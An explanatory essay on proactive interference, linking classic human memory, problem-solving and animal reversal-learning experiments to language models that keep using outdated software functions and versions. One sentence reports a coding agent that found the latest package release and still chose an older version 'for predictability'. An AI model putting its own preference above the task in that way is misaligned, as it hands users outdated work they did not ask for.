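# Proactive interference in people and language models: why old rules persist after new ones are taught

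## What proactive interference is and where it could arise in a language model

Proactive interference occurs when earlier learning makes new material harder to learn or recall. Someone who changes a password after several years will often keep typing the old one for days, even though they can recite the new one. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1890s, mostly with word lists and decks of cards.

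Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, make similar errors. Programmers build software using libraries, which are shared collections of ready-made functions. A library's maintainers sometimes rename or move a function, and a coding assistant may keep using the old name. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 270 changed or newly added functions from popular Python libraries. They asked eleven models to write a short program using each one and included a description of the change in the prompt. One description stated that `scipy.histogram` had been removed and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. On average, a quarter of the programs did not follow the description at all. When a library had retired a function and named a replacement, GPT-4o mini used the replacement 89% of the time, while a mid-sized version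 of CodeLlama, a model from 2023, used it only 16% of the time.

Some of these failures are probably not interference. Ashik and colleagues also looked at the 195 programs that still ignored the change after the models had received full documentation and instructions to check their own work. Of these, 16% used the old function alone, and another 42% left out what the update required. Only the 16% are clearly intrusions, which are errors where the superseded answer appears in place of the current one. Some of the omissions may also come from an old habit, because a call that lacks a newly required setting can look the same as a call that was correct before the update.

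### The A-B, A-C design

Psychologists pin the idea down with an experiment called the A-B, A-C design. Participants learn pairs in which a cue (A) goes with an answer (B), and later learn pairs in which the same cue goes with a different answer (C). Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *Buildup and release from proactive interference*, give the example of house-RENT followed by house-LEASE. If learning RENT makes LEASE harder to recall, that is proactive interference. Retroactive interference runs the other way, with later learning making earlier learning harder to recall, so that LEASE now gets in the way of RENT. (Training a neural network on new material can produce an extreme case, catastrophic forgetting, in which old abilities collapse.)

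| Group | Learns first | Learns next | Must recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive interference | A-B | A-C | C |
| Its control | nothing relevant | A-C | C |
| Retroactive interference | A-B | A-C | B |
| Its control | A-B | nothing relevant | B |

In the password example, A is the account, B is the old password and C is the new one. Typing B at the login page is a proactive error. Forgetting B a year later, when you need it to open an old backup, is a retroactive one.

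No claim of proactive interference is secure without a control group that learns only A-C, but this group is easy to leave out. Suppose that 40% of people who replace an old password with a new twelve-character one forget the new one within a week. If 40% of people who never had an earlier password on that site also forget it, the old password did not cause the forgetting, and the new one is just hard to remember. An intrusion suggests interference because the wrong answer comes from earlier learning, but it may be only a guess by someone who never learned the new answer.

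Experimenters use two kinds of control. In one, a control group spends the first phase on an unrelated activity, which measures the total impairment from earlier learning, including any caused by tiredness or a drop in attention. In the other, everyone learns a first list, and the control pairs on the next list have new cues as well as new answers. This keeps the amount of earlier learning equal, so any remaining difference comes from the shared cue.

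John Bergström ran what appear to be the first experiments on interference in memory. *Interference theory*, a handbook chapter on the history of the field by the psychologist Colin MacLeod, traces them to two articles of 1893 and 1894, though popular accounts give 1892. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards, each bearing one of ten words or pictures, into piles. He then reshuffled the deck, rearranged the positions of the piles and had them sort again. They took considerably longer and often put cards where the right pile used to be. As a control, he gave them a second deck with new cues, meaning different words or pictures. The two sorts then took almost the same time, so fatigue could not explain the slowdown. The slowdown also shrank as he lengthened the pause between sorts from three seconds to eight minutes. Bergström concluded that the old associations were still present and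 interfering.

Wholly new functions in a software library can roughly stand in for the missing control group, because they have no older form to compete with them. When the prompt included full documentation, Ashik and colleagues found that 87% of programs adopted a change to an existing function, while their figures for newly added functions average about 97%. The difference is in the direction interference predicts, but the two tests were not equivalent. A program passed the test for a new function if it attempted to call it, whereas a program using a modified function had to show the altered detail, often a single parameter.

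Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *NovelAPIBench*. They kept only tasks that a model had failed three times without help, gave it examples of the function in use, and ran the resulting code. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, succeeded on 68.5% of tasks with new functions and 61.2% of tasks with changed ones. When the researchers added the function's signature (its name and the inputs it accepts), success rose only slightly on new functions, to 69.1%, but reached 71.4% on changed ones. These results fit two explanations. The model may have been filling gaps in the examples with the old form until the signature ruled it out, or, as Liu and colleagues favour, the examples may not always show what has changed.

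### Three failures that look alike

A person or a model may keep giving the old answer for any of several reasons, and the output alone rarely shows which one.

A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the new one, rather than because the old one interferes. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave coding agents (models that plan, write and run code on their own) tasks that called for outside software packages. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, it did so in all 30 runs, for example writing version 4 of a common component when version 7 was current. If a release came out after the model's training data ended, the model has learned no newer version for the old one to compete with. The results are not evidence of interference, because the study had no comparison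 that could distinguish it from this kind of missing knowledge. The study did not need one, since its purpose was to block outdated versions whatever their cause.

The learner may also have stored the new answer but recall the old one instead. This is interference at retrieval, and psychologists detect it by changing the test. MacLeod describes a method that Barnes and Underwood introduced in 1959, in which people give both answers to each cue, so they don't have to choose between them. A later study by Postman and Keppel found that proactive interference built up only when people had to recall the answer, which also suggests a problem with retrieval rather than storage. The old memory can be active even when people answer correctly. In an experiment reported by Science News in *Old memories interfere with remembering new ones*, traces of the old memory appeared even when people correctly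 recalled the new one, and people answered more slowly when the two memories were about equally strong.

A model that gives an old answer when the new one is available has not necessarily made a retrieval error. In one run, Sharma and colleagues saw DeepSeek V4.1 Flash look up a package, find that the latest release was 26.7.0, and still pick 9.7.0 "for predictability". Taken at face value, that explanation describes a preference for the older version.

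The remaining possibility is that the learner knows the new rule but applies it only in some settings, like someone who types the new password on the laptop where they changed it and the old one on their phone. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of contradictory information in language models, describes how researchers find such inconsistencies by rephrasing a question and checking whether the answer changes. A model's habits can also vary by setting. Before writing version numbers for Maven, a system for managing Java packages, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the official registry in 24 of 30 runs, but for GitHub Actions it relied on memory every time. Testing only one of these would give a misleading picture of how often the model checks for updates.

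The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. More reminders will not help a model that lacks the new answer, and more training on the same examples may do little for a model that has the answer but uses it in too few situations.

### How a language model learns and reads

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the network predicts text from a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual text more probable. Most of a model's factual knowledge and programming habits come from this stage.

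The training algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Conversations with the model do not change them. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to replace particular answers and behaviors.

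The context is the text that the model reads when it answers, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents retrieved by a search. A correction in the context can take effect at once, but it lasts only while that text remains there. The network draws on the context through attention, which scores the earlier pieces of text for relevance at each step and takes more information from those with higher scores. If the context contains an outdated value and a current one under the same label, both may score highly.

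### Where old and new can compete

Both the old answer and its replacement can therefore sit either in the weights or in the context, which gives three contests in which proactive interference could occur. They line up with three kinds of "knowledge conflict" that Xu and colleagues distinguished in 2024, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises them: contradictions within the context, between context and weights, and within the weights. A conflict, however, needs only two sources that disagree. Interference also needs an order, with the outdated answer learned before the current one, and it needs a measurable cost. (An outdated document in the prompt can contradict fresher weights, but there the model meets the old fact last, so any harm would be retroactive.)

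Proactive interference could arise when old and new information are both in a model's context. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of labels and values in which later values replaced earlier ones, then asked for the latest. As the number of updates grew, the models returned outdated values more often. In the closest human experiments, people learn several similar lists in one sitting and must recall the last. However, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that proactive interference exceeded retroactive interference in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual human finding.

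**Old weights against new context.** In the example of the coding assistant and the renamed function, training has made one answer the default, but the prompt calls for another. The closest human experiments test what people do with a practised habit when circumstances change. They include studies of mental set, in which people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one would work. The comparison is imperfect because practising a new rule also changes a person's long-term memory, whereas corrections in a conversation don't change the model's weights.

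Interference can arise within the weights when developers train a new answer into a model that already has a strong old one. They can fine-tune the model or edit selected weights directly, as *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) does for outdated programming functions. This case most resembles the classic A-B, A-C experiment, in which people learn both lists through repeated practice and take the test later. It is also harder to control from outside the model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that extra context gives some control over a conflict between prompt and weights, and contrasts this with contradictions that originate in the training data.

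Pretraining fits this pattern badly because it mixes text from many years, so a model need not have learned the older form of a function first. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models trained on such a mixture handle 29 versions of three Python libraries. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 points on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on functions that had changed. Naming the required version in the prompt did not help. When models had to write out a function's inputs from memory, roughly 6 to 14% of what they wrote belonged to a different version, and this share was higher when the requested version was more recent.

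Those misplaced inputs look like intrusions, but the six-point gap probably overstates the interference. An unchanged function is like an A-B, A-B pair in the memory experiments, because every year of code gives the model more practice at the same correct answer. A changed function's examples are split between forms, and the newest form may have had the least time to accumulate them. Having fewer examples could lower the model's scores even if the older forms didn't interfere. A cleaner test would hold constant the number of examples of the current form and vary only whether the model had learned an older form first. Researchers can do this in fine-tuning, where they choose both the examples and their order.

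## Memory experiments on people: how old lists disturb new ones

For decades, many psychologists overlooked how much the participants in their memory experiments had already learned in earlier laboratory sessions.

### Forgetting over a day

Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first forgetting curve in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, tested himself after various delays, and found that he forgot much of the material quickly. Later researchers reported very different rates of forgetting, even though they used similar syllables and students and had everyone study a list until they could recite it perfectly once. Some found that people lost only 20% of the list after a day, and others nearly 80%, as Wixted (2004) recounts in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*.

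In 1957 Benton Underwood collected every study he could find in which people learned a final list and took a test on it 24 hours later, provided he could work out how many lists they had learned before it. The more earlier lists people had learned, the less they recalled of the last one, and the number of earlier lists accounted for nearly all of the difference in recall between studies.

Ebbinghaus was his own subject and had memorised a vast number of lists, so his forgetting curve showed how fast someone forgets under very heavy proactive interference. According to MacLeod, Underwood thought published forgetting rates might be three times too high. In his 1960s encyclopedia entry *Forgetting*, Underwood put the loss at only 15 to 20% over 24 hours for someone who had never learned a list in a laboratory before.

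Comparing studies can mislead if they also differ in other ways, but Greenberg and Underwood had already seen the same decline within a single experiment in 1950. A bigger limitation is that Underwood counted only studies in which people had learned the earlier lists in concentrated sessions. He and Ekstrand later found that the interference disappeared when people spread their learning of the old list over four days. Wixted argues that most learning outside the laboratory is spread out this way, and that proactive interference may therefore explain little everyday forgetting.

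Underwood had hoped that proactive interference would explain everyday forgetting too. He proposed that even the 15 to 20% loss came from language habits that people brought with them. A 20-year-old has had two decades to learn things that conflict with the list before studying it, and only one day to learn them afterwards. In 1960 he and Leo Postman tested the idea by comparing three-letter words, such as "age" and "end", with fragments such as "ati" and "est". If he was right, people should have forgotten the words faster, because the words had many more existing associations that could return. Over a week, people forgot both at the same rate.

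This failure matters for language models because years of ordinary language use are the closest human equivalent of pretraining. The list experiments show clearly that one recently learned list can disturb another, but they are much weaker evidence that lifelong habits disturb new learning in the same way.

### Forgetting over a few seconds

In 1959 Lloyd and Margaret Peterson reported that people could forget three letters in well under a minute. An experimenter read out three consonants and had the participant count backwards from a three-digit number to prevent rehearsal. Recall was almost perfect after three seconds of counting and below 10% after 18 seconds. The memory seemed simply to fade, but these figures were averages over the many trials each person had completed.

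Keppel and Underwood (1962) looked at the first three trials separately. On the first trial, people forgot almost nothing, however long they had been counting. In one experiment, recall levelled off at about 99% on the first trial and at 58% by the third. Keppel and Underwood described "a severe proactive effect produced by a single prior item".

Counting for eighteen seconds caused little forgetting until people had other letters in memory to confuse with the current ones. Tiredness is unlikely to explain forgetting after only two trials. In 1963 Wickens, Born and Allen also found very little forgetting when the type of material changed from trial to trial, which we would not expect if tiredness were the cause.

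This procedure has no word pairs, but it resembles an A-B, A-C experiment with many steps because the question (what were the letters?) stays the same and only the correct answer changes. Wang and Sun's test of language models has a similar structure, with one label taking a series of values.

### What happens to the old answers

When people learn a new answer to an old cue, they might lose the old answer or merely become less likely to give it. In 1954 Briggs showed people a cue from time to time and asked for the first answer that came to mind. As they practised the second list, they gave fewer answers from the first. After the practice ended, the first-list answers began to return without retraining.

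Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, a term from research on animal learning. A rat that has stopped pressing a bar because food no longer follows will often start pressing again after a break.

Briggs asked for only one answer, which makes his results hard to interpret. Someone who has learned house-RENT and then house-LEASE may say LEASE because it is now the stronger of the two, while still remembering RENT. Barnes and Underwood removed this ambiguity in 1959 by asking for both answers. With more practice on the second list, people recalled more of the new answers but fewer of the old ones, even though they did not have to choose between them. They had therefore lost access to some of the first list. Barnes and Underwood thought that people had become less inclined to produce the old answers but had not truly forgotten them. Spontaneous recovery supports this view, since a permanently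 lost answer could not come back without retraining.

Later experiments complicated this account. In 1971 Martin showed that recall of the two answers was independent. If learning LEASE had directly weakened RENT, people who remembered LEASE should have been less likely to remember RENT, but they were not. Slamecka had already concluded in 1966 that people do not unlearn old associations when they learn new ones.

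Postman and his colleagues suggested that people suppress the whole set of answers from the first list while practising the second, and that the suppression then wears off. This could explain why recall of the first list falls overall, regardless of whether a person has learned the new answer to a particular cue. But MacLeod points out that the proposal did not specify how the suppression works.

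### Why the balance shifts with delay

Right after someone learns two lists, retroactive interference is usually the larger effect, because the second list is fresh and practising it has made the first list's answers less available. Over the following hours, the first list recovers some of its strength and people forget parts of the second, so proactive interference grows. Slamecka and Neath explain the shift in a similar way in another encyclopedia entry called *Forgetting*. According to Underwood's entry, the two kinds of interference are about equal after 24 hours.

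In a 1948 experiment by Underwood, people learned an A-B list and then an A-C list in quick succession. Five hours later, they recalled more of the second list than of the first. After two days, they recalled no less of the first list than before, but their recall of the second had fallen to the same level. Intrusions had also become more common, and people now made more of them when trying to recall the second list than the first.

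Recall of the first list held steady between five hours and two days. People normally go on forgetting a list over that period, so something was probably offsetting the usual loss. For the same reason, someone who changes a password on Friday and types the new one correctly all afternoon may type the old one after a two-week holiday.

Another possible explanation, which Underwood suggested in 1945, is that people gradually lose track of which answer belongs to which list. They might still remember both RENT and LEASE, but not which one they learned second. A test that asks for both answers and their lists can help separate this explanation from recovery of the old answers. If the old answers recover, people should produce more of them after a delay. If they only lose track of the lists, they should produce the same number but assign more of them to the wrong list. Slamecka and Neath report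 that experiments have found a real improvement in recall of the first list, which favours recovery, although both processes could contribute.

Under either explanation, a test given right after the second list will underestimate proactive interference. Someone who passes it may still go back to the old answers a few days later.

### Working memory and resistance to interference

Some people withstand proactive interference better than others. Kane and Engle (2000), in *Working-Memory Capacity, Proactive Interference, and Divided Attention*, linked this to working memory, the limited information people can keep in mind while doing something else. They measured its capacity by having students check simple sums and remember a word that followed each one. Students in the top quarter, whom they invited back for the first experiment, averaged 25.2 out of 60, and those in the bottom quarter averaged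 6.7.

The 192 students in this experiment studied four lists of ten words. The first three lists came from one category, such as animals, and the fourth came from another, such as occupations. After each list they counted aloud for 16 seconds, alternating letters and numbers, and then had 20 seconds to recall the words. Kane and Engle measured interference as the percentage by which each person's score fell from the first list to later ones.

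Recall fell by a larger share on the second and third lists in students with low capacity than in those with high capacity. On the fourth list, it returned to within about 1% of its original level in the high-capacity group and 11% in the low-capacity group. Tiredness would have lowered recall on the fourth list too, so the earlier drop came mostly from the similarity of the lists.

A second experiment, with 216 students, suggests that capacity matters mainly when earlier lists can interfere. The two groups recalled almost the same number of words from the first list, 6.19 and 5.94, and differed only on later lists. The similar first-list scores help reconcile these results with the claim in Underwood's encyclopedia entry that slow and fast learners forget a single list at the same rate if they have learned it equally well. His evidence came from people who had learned no earlier lists.

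Kane and Engle also tested why high-capacity students had less interference. They had some students tap an awkward sequence with their fingers, which takes attention, while studying or recalling the words. Tapping raised the high-capacity students' interference to the level of the low-capacity students, whose own interference did not change. Kane and Engle concluded that people with high capacity normally use attention to keep earlier words from interfering, both when they learn a list and when they recall it.

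That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has weak points. The difference in how tapping affected the two groups was borderline statistically significant in the first experiment, though clearer in the second. Some comparisons were no longer significant when Kane and Engle analysed the number of words recalled instead of the proportion lost. Tapping also reduced the low-capacity students' first-list recall by about 20% in the second experiment, so they may have had less old material to cause interference later.

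It is also possible that susceptibility to interference lowers measured capacity. The capacity test had students remember fifteen short lists in a row, so anyone prone to mixing up lists would do badly on it. MacLeod mentions a proposal by Endress and Szabó that interference may be why working memory seems so limited.

### Updating what is in mind

People often replace items in working memory, for instance when keeping score in a game. In 2009 Oberauer and Vockenberg studied this by having people remember several letters or patterns, each in its own position on a screen. New items then replaced the old ones, up to 20 times in a trial.

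Participants processed an update faster when a discarded item reappeared in its old position than when it reappeared somewhere else. They must have kept some memory of where it had been, even though they no longer needed it. Oberauer and Vockenberg called these leftover links between items and positions "lingering bindings".

With one exception, however, people did not become slower or less accurate as the updates accumulated, even though the old links survived. Keppel and Underwood's participants got much worse within three trials. A likely reason for the difference is that people in the updating task could keep the current items in mind throughout, whereas Keppel and Underwood's participants had to count backwards, which prevented this, and then retrieve the letters. Wang and Sun's language models got worse as updates accumulated, so they looked more like the people who had counted backwards.

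### Regularities and exceptions

When people make a mistake on a new list, they often give an old answer. Fuchs and Melton reported in 1964 that many errors on short-term memory tests were items from earlier trials, especially the trial just before. MacLeod cites an experiment by Bugelski in which words from the first list still turned up when people were learning the tenth.

Intrusions are nevertheless a poor measure of how much interference there is. Most of Kane and Engle's participants made none, even though they recalled fewer words with each new list. Melton and Irwin found a similar mismatch in a 1940 study of retroactive interference. The more people practised a second list, the worse they recalled the first, but beyond a certain point they gave fewer second-list answers by mistake.

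People may think of a wrong answer without saying it. Rosen and Engle (1997) found evidence of this when they asked people to name as many animals as they could. When participants were encouraged to say every animal that came to mind, including repeats, those with low working-memory capacity produced many more names, almost all of them repeats. They had apparently been checking their answers and leaving out those already given. Counting only spoken errors would have missed this, whereas comparing recall with a control group reveals missing answers as well as wrong ones.

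More old learning generally means more interference, but on short-term tests the first few items cause most of it, and the effect then levels off. Spacing out the old learning usually strengthens memory, yet it removed the interference in Underwood and Ekstrand's experiment, so the strength of the old answers cannot be the whole explanation. People may find it easier to tell two lists apart when they learned one over several days and the other in a single sitting.

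Underwood considered similar material and similar surroundings by far the most important causes of forgetting. Interference is usually strongest when two lists share their cues, but it can occur without any shared cues. In 1964 McGovern found that people who learned a second list recalled the first worse than people who learned no second list, even when the second list's cues and answers were entirely new. Her result concerned retroactive interference, but it shows why the choice of control group can change the size of the effect. Bäuml and Kliegl (2012) list three ways to reduce proactive interference without changing the words: telling people to forget the old material, testing them on it, and changing their mental context.

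Proactive interference increases with a longer wait between the new list and the test, but tends to decrease with a longer wait between the old list and the new one. Bergström saw this decrease when he lengthened the pause between card sorts, and Maslow reported it for word lists in 1934. In Ray's 1945 study, however, interference rose and then fell as the gap between the lists grew from nothing to two days and then to two weeks. MacLeod relates this to the idea that an old list interferes most at intermediate strength, when people have neither just learned it nor almost forgotten it.

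## Experiments on problem solving and changed rules in people

In a list experiment, the old answer is wrong once the task calls for the second list. In daily life, an old method often still works after a better one appears, and people may get no signal when it stops working. Psychologists have studied both situations with arithmetic puzzles, chess positions and sorting tasks whose rules change.

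### The water jars

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three imaginary jars. For example, jar A might hold 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, with a goal of 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people five or six practice problems with this solution, B − A − 2C, followed by problems with a shorter solution.

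| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Both methods solve a critical problem, but only the short one solves an extinction problem. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of the people who had practised the long method kept using it on the critical problems, and 64% failed to solve the extinction problem. In a control group that skipped the practice and began with the critical problems, only 5% failed to solve it. Luchins called this persistence *Einstellung*, which English-speaking psychologists translate as mental set.

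Luchins also stated that any practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this on 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then attempted two critical problems, one extinction problem and two more critical problems.

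| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single practice problem was enough to stop most students from using the short method, so Luchins was roughly right about the early critical problems. He was wrong about the extinction problem, which nearly everyone solved after ten or fewer practice problems but fewer than half solved after forty. However, some groups had only about ten students, and the trend on the extinction problem was barely statistically significant.

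All the students who had solved ten practice problems found the short method when they needed it, but 40% of them did not use it on both of the next two problems.

Luchins's participants did much worse on the extinction problem than students with a similar amount of practice did in 2009. Time pressure may explain some of the gap, since Luchins found that people were more likely to keep using the long method when he hurried them.

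### When keeping the old method is reasonable

Using B − A − 2C on a critical problem still gives the right answer. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practised person can apply this long method in a few seconds, and that looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the shortcut (Futility Closet, *The Einstellung Effect*, 2022), so many could find it once they had a reason to look.

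Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a problem solver starts with a preference for whatever has worked before and tries to earn as much reward as possible, but can move away from that preference only as far as limited time allows. They reanalysed Luchins's published data and found that the model could explain all the effects he observed, including those of warnings, time pressure and mixing different types of problem.

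That is good evidence that keeping the old method can be a sensible use of limited time. It does not show that people make this trade-off, because a simple habit that grows with practice could produce some of the same patterns. The old method also fails on the extinction problem, where it gives 42 when the goal is 25, so a person who never abandons it ends up with no answer.

Preferring an old method and being unable to find a new one may be separate effects. Shulman describes a 1950 experiment in which Robert Harris put some students under stress, for example by criticising them or giving them an unsolvable task. The stressed students used the long method on a critical problem no more often than the others did, but they took longer to solve an extinction problem. Harris used only one problem of each kind, so this is weak evidence on its own. It fits Crooks and McNeil's finding that one practice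 problem changed which method students preferred, but only much longer practice stopped them from finding the alternative.

Many tests of language models need the same distinction. If a coding assistant can use a deprecated function that still runs, the task resembles a critical problem, because the program may still work. If the maintainers have removed the function, the task resembles an extinction problem, because the old habit makes the program fail.

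### What chess experts overlook

A few minutes of practice with imaginary jars is a poor model of a habit built up over years, so Bilalić and colleagues tested strong chess players on a position with two ways to force a win. One was a five-move sequence called smothered mate, in which a player sacrifices the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. Serious players learn it young, so the experiment needed no practice problems. The other way to win was less familiar but took only three moves.

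The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. All six grandmasters found the three-move win, but only three of the six international masters did. In the next two ranks, 2 of 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters found it, though candidate masters are still far better than the average club player. The researchers then moved one bishop so that smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter win found it.

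To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to weaker players who had not seen the original. None of the average players solved it, just as none of the candidate masters had found the shorter solution when smothered mate was available. Across the ranks, a familiar solution lowered performance by about three standard deviations of chess skill, a gap at which the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game. Twelve other strong players, who had seen both solutions, guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

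These figures may overstate how strongly the familiar idea kept players from finding the better one. Candidate masters who missed the short win typically looked for it for only about eight seconds before settling on smothered mate. When smothered mate was impossible, they needed two minutes on average to find the same win, so some might have found it in the original position if they had kept looking. But the players who did find it there usually needed no more than ten seconds, so longer searching does not explain their success.

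Eye-movement recordings help explain what happens during those few seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that a player's first idea draws attention towards information that fits it and away from information that does not, even when the player believes they are looking for alternatives. A player may therefore sincerely report having searched for a better move while looking mostly at the parts of the board that matter for the first one.

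Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same bias in an eye-movement study. However, when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. People seem most likely to get stuck when the old idea is good enough that nothing prompts them to reject it.

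Skill gave the players the familiar idea that got in the way, but the most skilled players were the least likely to be trapped by it. Bilalić and colleagues found that even the grandmasters noticed smothered mate first, and suggest that grandmasters also know the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind in the few seconds they spend checking. If so, the strength of the old habit matters less than how well someone knows the alternative.

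An earlier chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma shows that learning one alternative may not help people notice another. After practising smothered mate, 10 of 12 players missed two shorter wins in the next position. Saariluoma then had half of them practise one of the shorter wins and half practise the other. When they saw the position again, both groups used the win they had just practised and overlooked the other.

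The chess studies kept the rules of chess, but in 1989 Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new version against a computer. Changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted experts more than novices, yet the experts still played better overall. Experience can therefore slow a person's adaptation to a new rule even if they still outperform someone with no experience. Looking only at final scores would hide the slowdown.

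### Finding a new rule from feedback

Luchins's participants could check their own answers with arithmetic. In other experiments, the experimenter says only whether each answer is right or wrong, and people have to work out a hidden rule from that feedback.

In 1971 the psychologist Marvin Levine reported a study in which participants first solved problems with complicated rules, where the correct choice followed a sequence of left and right positions. They then received a problem with a very simple rule, such as always choosing the same symbol from a pair. Many did not learn the simple rule, even though they received accurate feedback after every choice.

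Levine's explanation was that people were searching a set of hypotheses that did not include the correct rule. The early problems had taught them to expect a position sequence, so when feedback ruled out one sequence, they tried another. There are so many possible sequences that someone who considers only those can keep eliminating them without ever trying "choose the A", however much feedback they get.

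This differs from the interference in list experiments because Levine's participants kept an assumption about what kind of answer to look for, rather than repeating an old answer. Each sequence they tried could be new to them, so an experimenter who counted only intrusions would miss the harm.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Esta Berg described in 1948, measures a more direct kind of persistence. Each card shows one or more coloured shapes, and the participant matches it to one of four sample cards. A card with two red stars could go with the red sample, the star sample or the sample showing two shapes. The experimenter does not reveal the matching rule, only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning, for example from colour to shape.

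The experimenter learns little from the first mistake after a rule change, since the participant had no way to know the rule had changed. Perseveration means continuing to sort by colour after repeated feedback that colour is wrong. Clinicians use the test to look for frontal lobe problems, and researchers have since given versions of it to language models.

People may make many perseverative errors because they missed the significance of the feedback, knew that colour was wrong but couldn't stop using it, or had no better rule to try. The number of errors isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Scoring can also be ambiguous, because when a card matches the same sample in both colour and number, placing it with that sample fits either rule. The total number of trials someone needs to learn the new rule is even less informative, as experiments on rats have shown.

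### When extra practice speeds up a change

In the simplest experiments on rule changes, experimenters teach an animal that one of two options brings a reward, then swap which one is rewarded. Since the 1950s, psychologists have repeatedly found that rats given extra practice before the swap learn the new rule in fewer trials, even though the extra practice ought to make the swap harder. They call this the overtraining reversal effect.

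In *More rapid reversal learning following overtraining in the rat*, Dhawan, Tait and Brown (2019) trained 22 rats to find cereal in one of two bowls. Some rats had to use the smell of the bowl to find the food, and others the material they dug through. Once a rat had chosen correctly six times in a row, it either moved on or received 30 more trials. The researchers then swapped the meanings of the two smells or materials. Rats given the extra trials learned the reversed rule in 11.2 trials on average, and the others in 16.5.

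The rats with extra practice nevertheless held on to the old rule for longer. They made an average of 3.9 wrong choices before their first correct one, compared with 1.6 for the other rats. Early in the reversal, when they came to the newly correct bowl first, they left it to dig in the old one 14 out of 17 times, while the other rats did so 5 out of 15 times. But after their first correct choice, 7 of the 11 rats with extra practice made no more mistakes, compared with only 1 of the 11 others.

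Dhawan and colleagues concluded that the extra trials had taught the rats which feature to attend to. Once a rat has learned that only smell matters, it has just one alternative to try when its usual smell stops working. A rat with less practice may give up the old choice sooner but then spend many trials guessing, because it has not yet learned to ignore the digging material.

If this is right, extra practice should slow learning when a different feature becomes relevant. Dhawan and colleagues tested this by giving the rats new bowls and making the previously irrelevant feature relevant. Rats with extra practice on smells needed 14.5 trials to learn a rule about digging material, compared with 9.4 for rats without it.

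Extra practice does not always speed up reversal. Sperling (1965), in *Reversal learning and resistance to extinction*, reviewed the rat experiments and concluded that it was more likely to help when rats had to learn an external cue, such as a visual one. When they had to learn a position, extra practice usually made no difference or slowed the reversal. In *Overtraining Effects on Reversal and Nonreversal Discrimination Shifts*, up to eight days of extra training had no effect on reversal in two experiments.

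Attention may explain some of these failures. A rat in a maze already pays close attention to location, so it learns little from extra training about which feature matters, and the training may only strengthen the old choice. This explanation fits the general pattern in the review but does not obviously account for every negative result.

The same reasoning could explain why extra practice hurt Crooks and McNeil's students. The long method uses all three jars in a fixed order, while the short one requires people to ignore the largest jar, so the change is more like a switch from smell to digging material than a swap between two smells. This comparison is speculative because it is between rats choosing bowls and students doing arithmetic. Still, the rat experiments show that the difficulty of a change depends on whether the new rule uses what the old practice taught, and not only on the amount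 of old practice.

### Intuitions that survive schooling

In 1960, Underwood and Postman failed to show that lifelong language habits made people forget newly learned lists faster. Research on science education offers better evidence that what people learned long ago can interfere with newer learning, though it measures the speed and accuracy of judgements rather than forgetting.

Children see the Sun move across the sky and conclude that it goes round the Earth, but later learn at school that the Earth goes round the Sun. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Shtulman and Valcarcel asked whether the first belief disappears. According to Scientific American, they had 150 college students judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. Half of the statements agreed with both science and intuition, such as "the Moon revolves around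 the Earth". The other half were statements on which science and intuition conflict, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun".

Students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed, across subjects as different as astronomy, genetics and evolution. Shtulman and Young's *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* gives another example from this research: people take longer to agree that bubbles have weight than to agree that bricks do.

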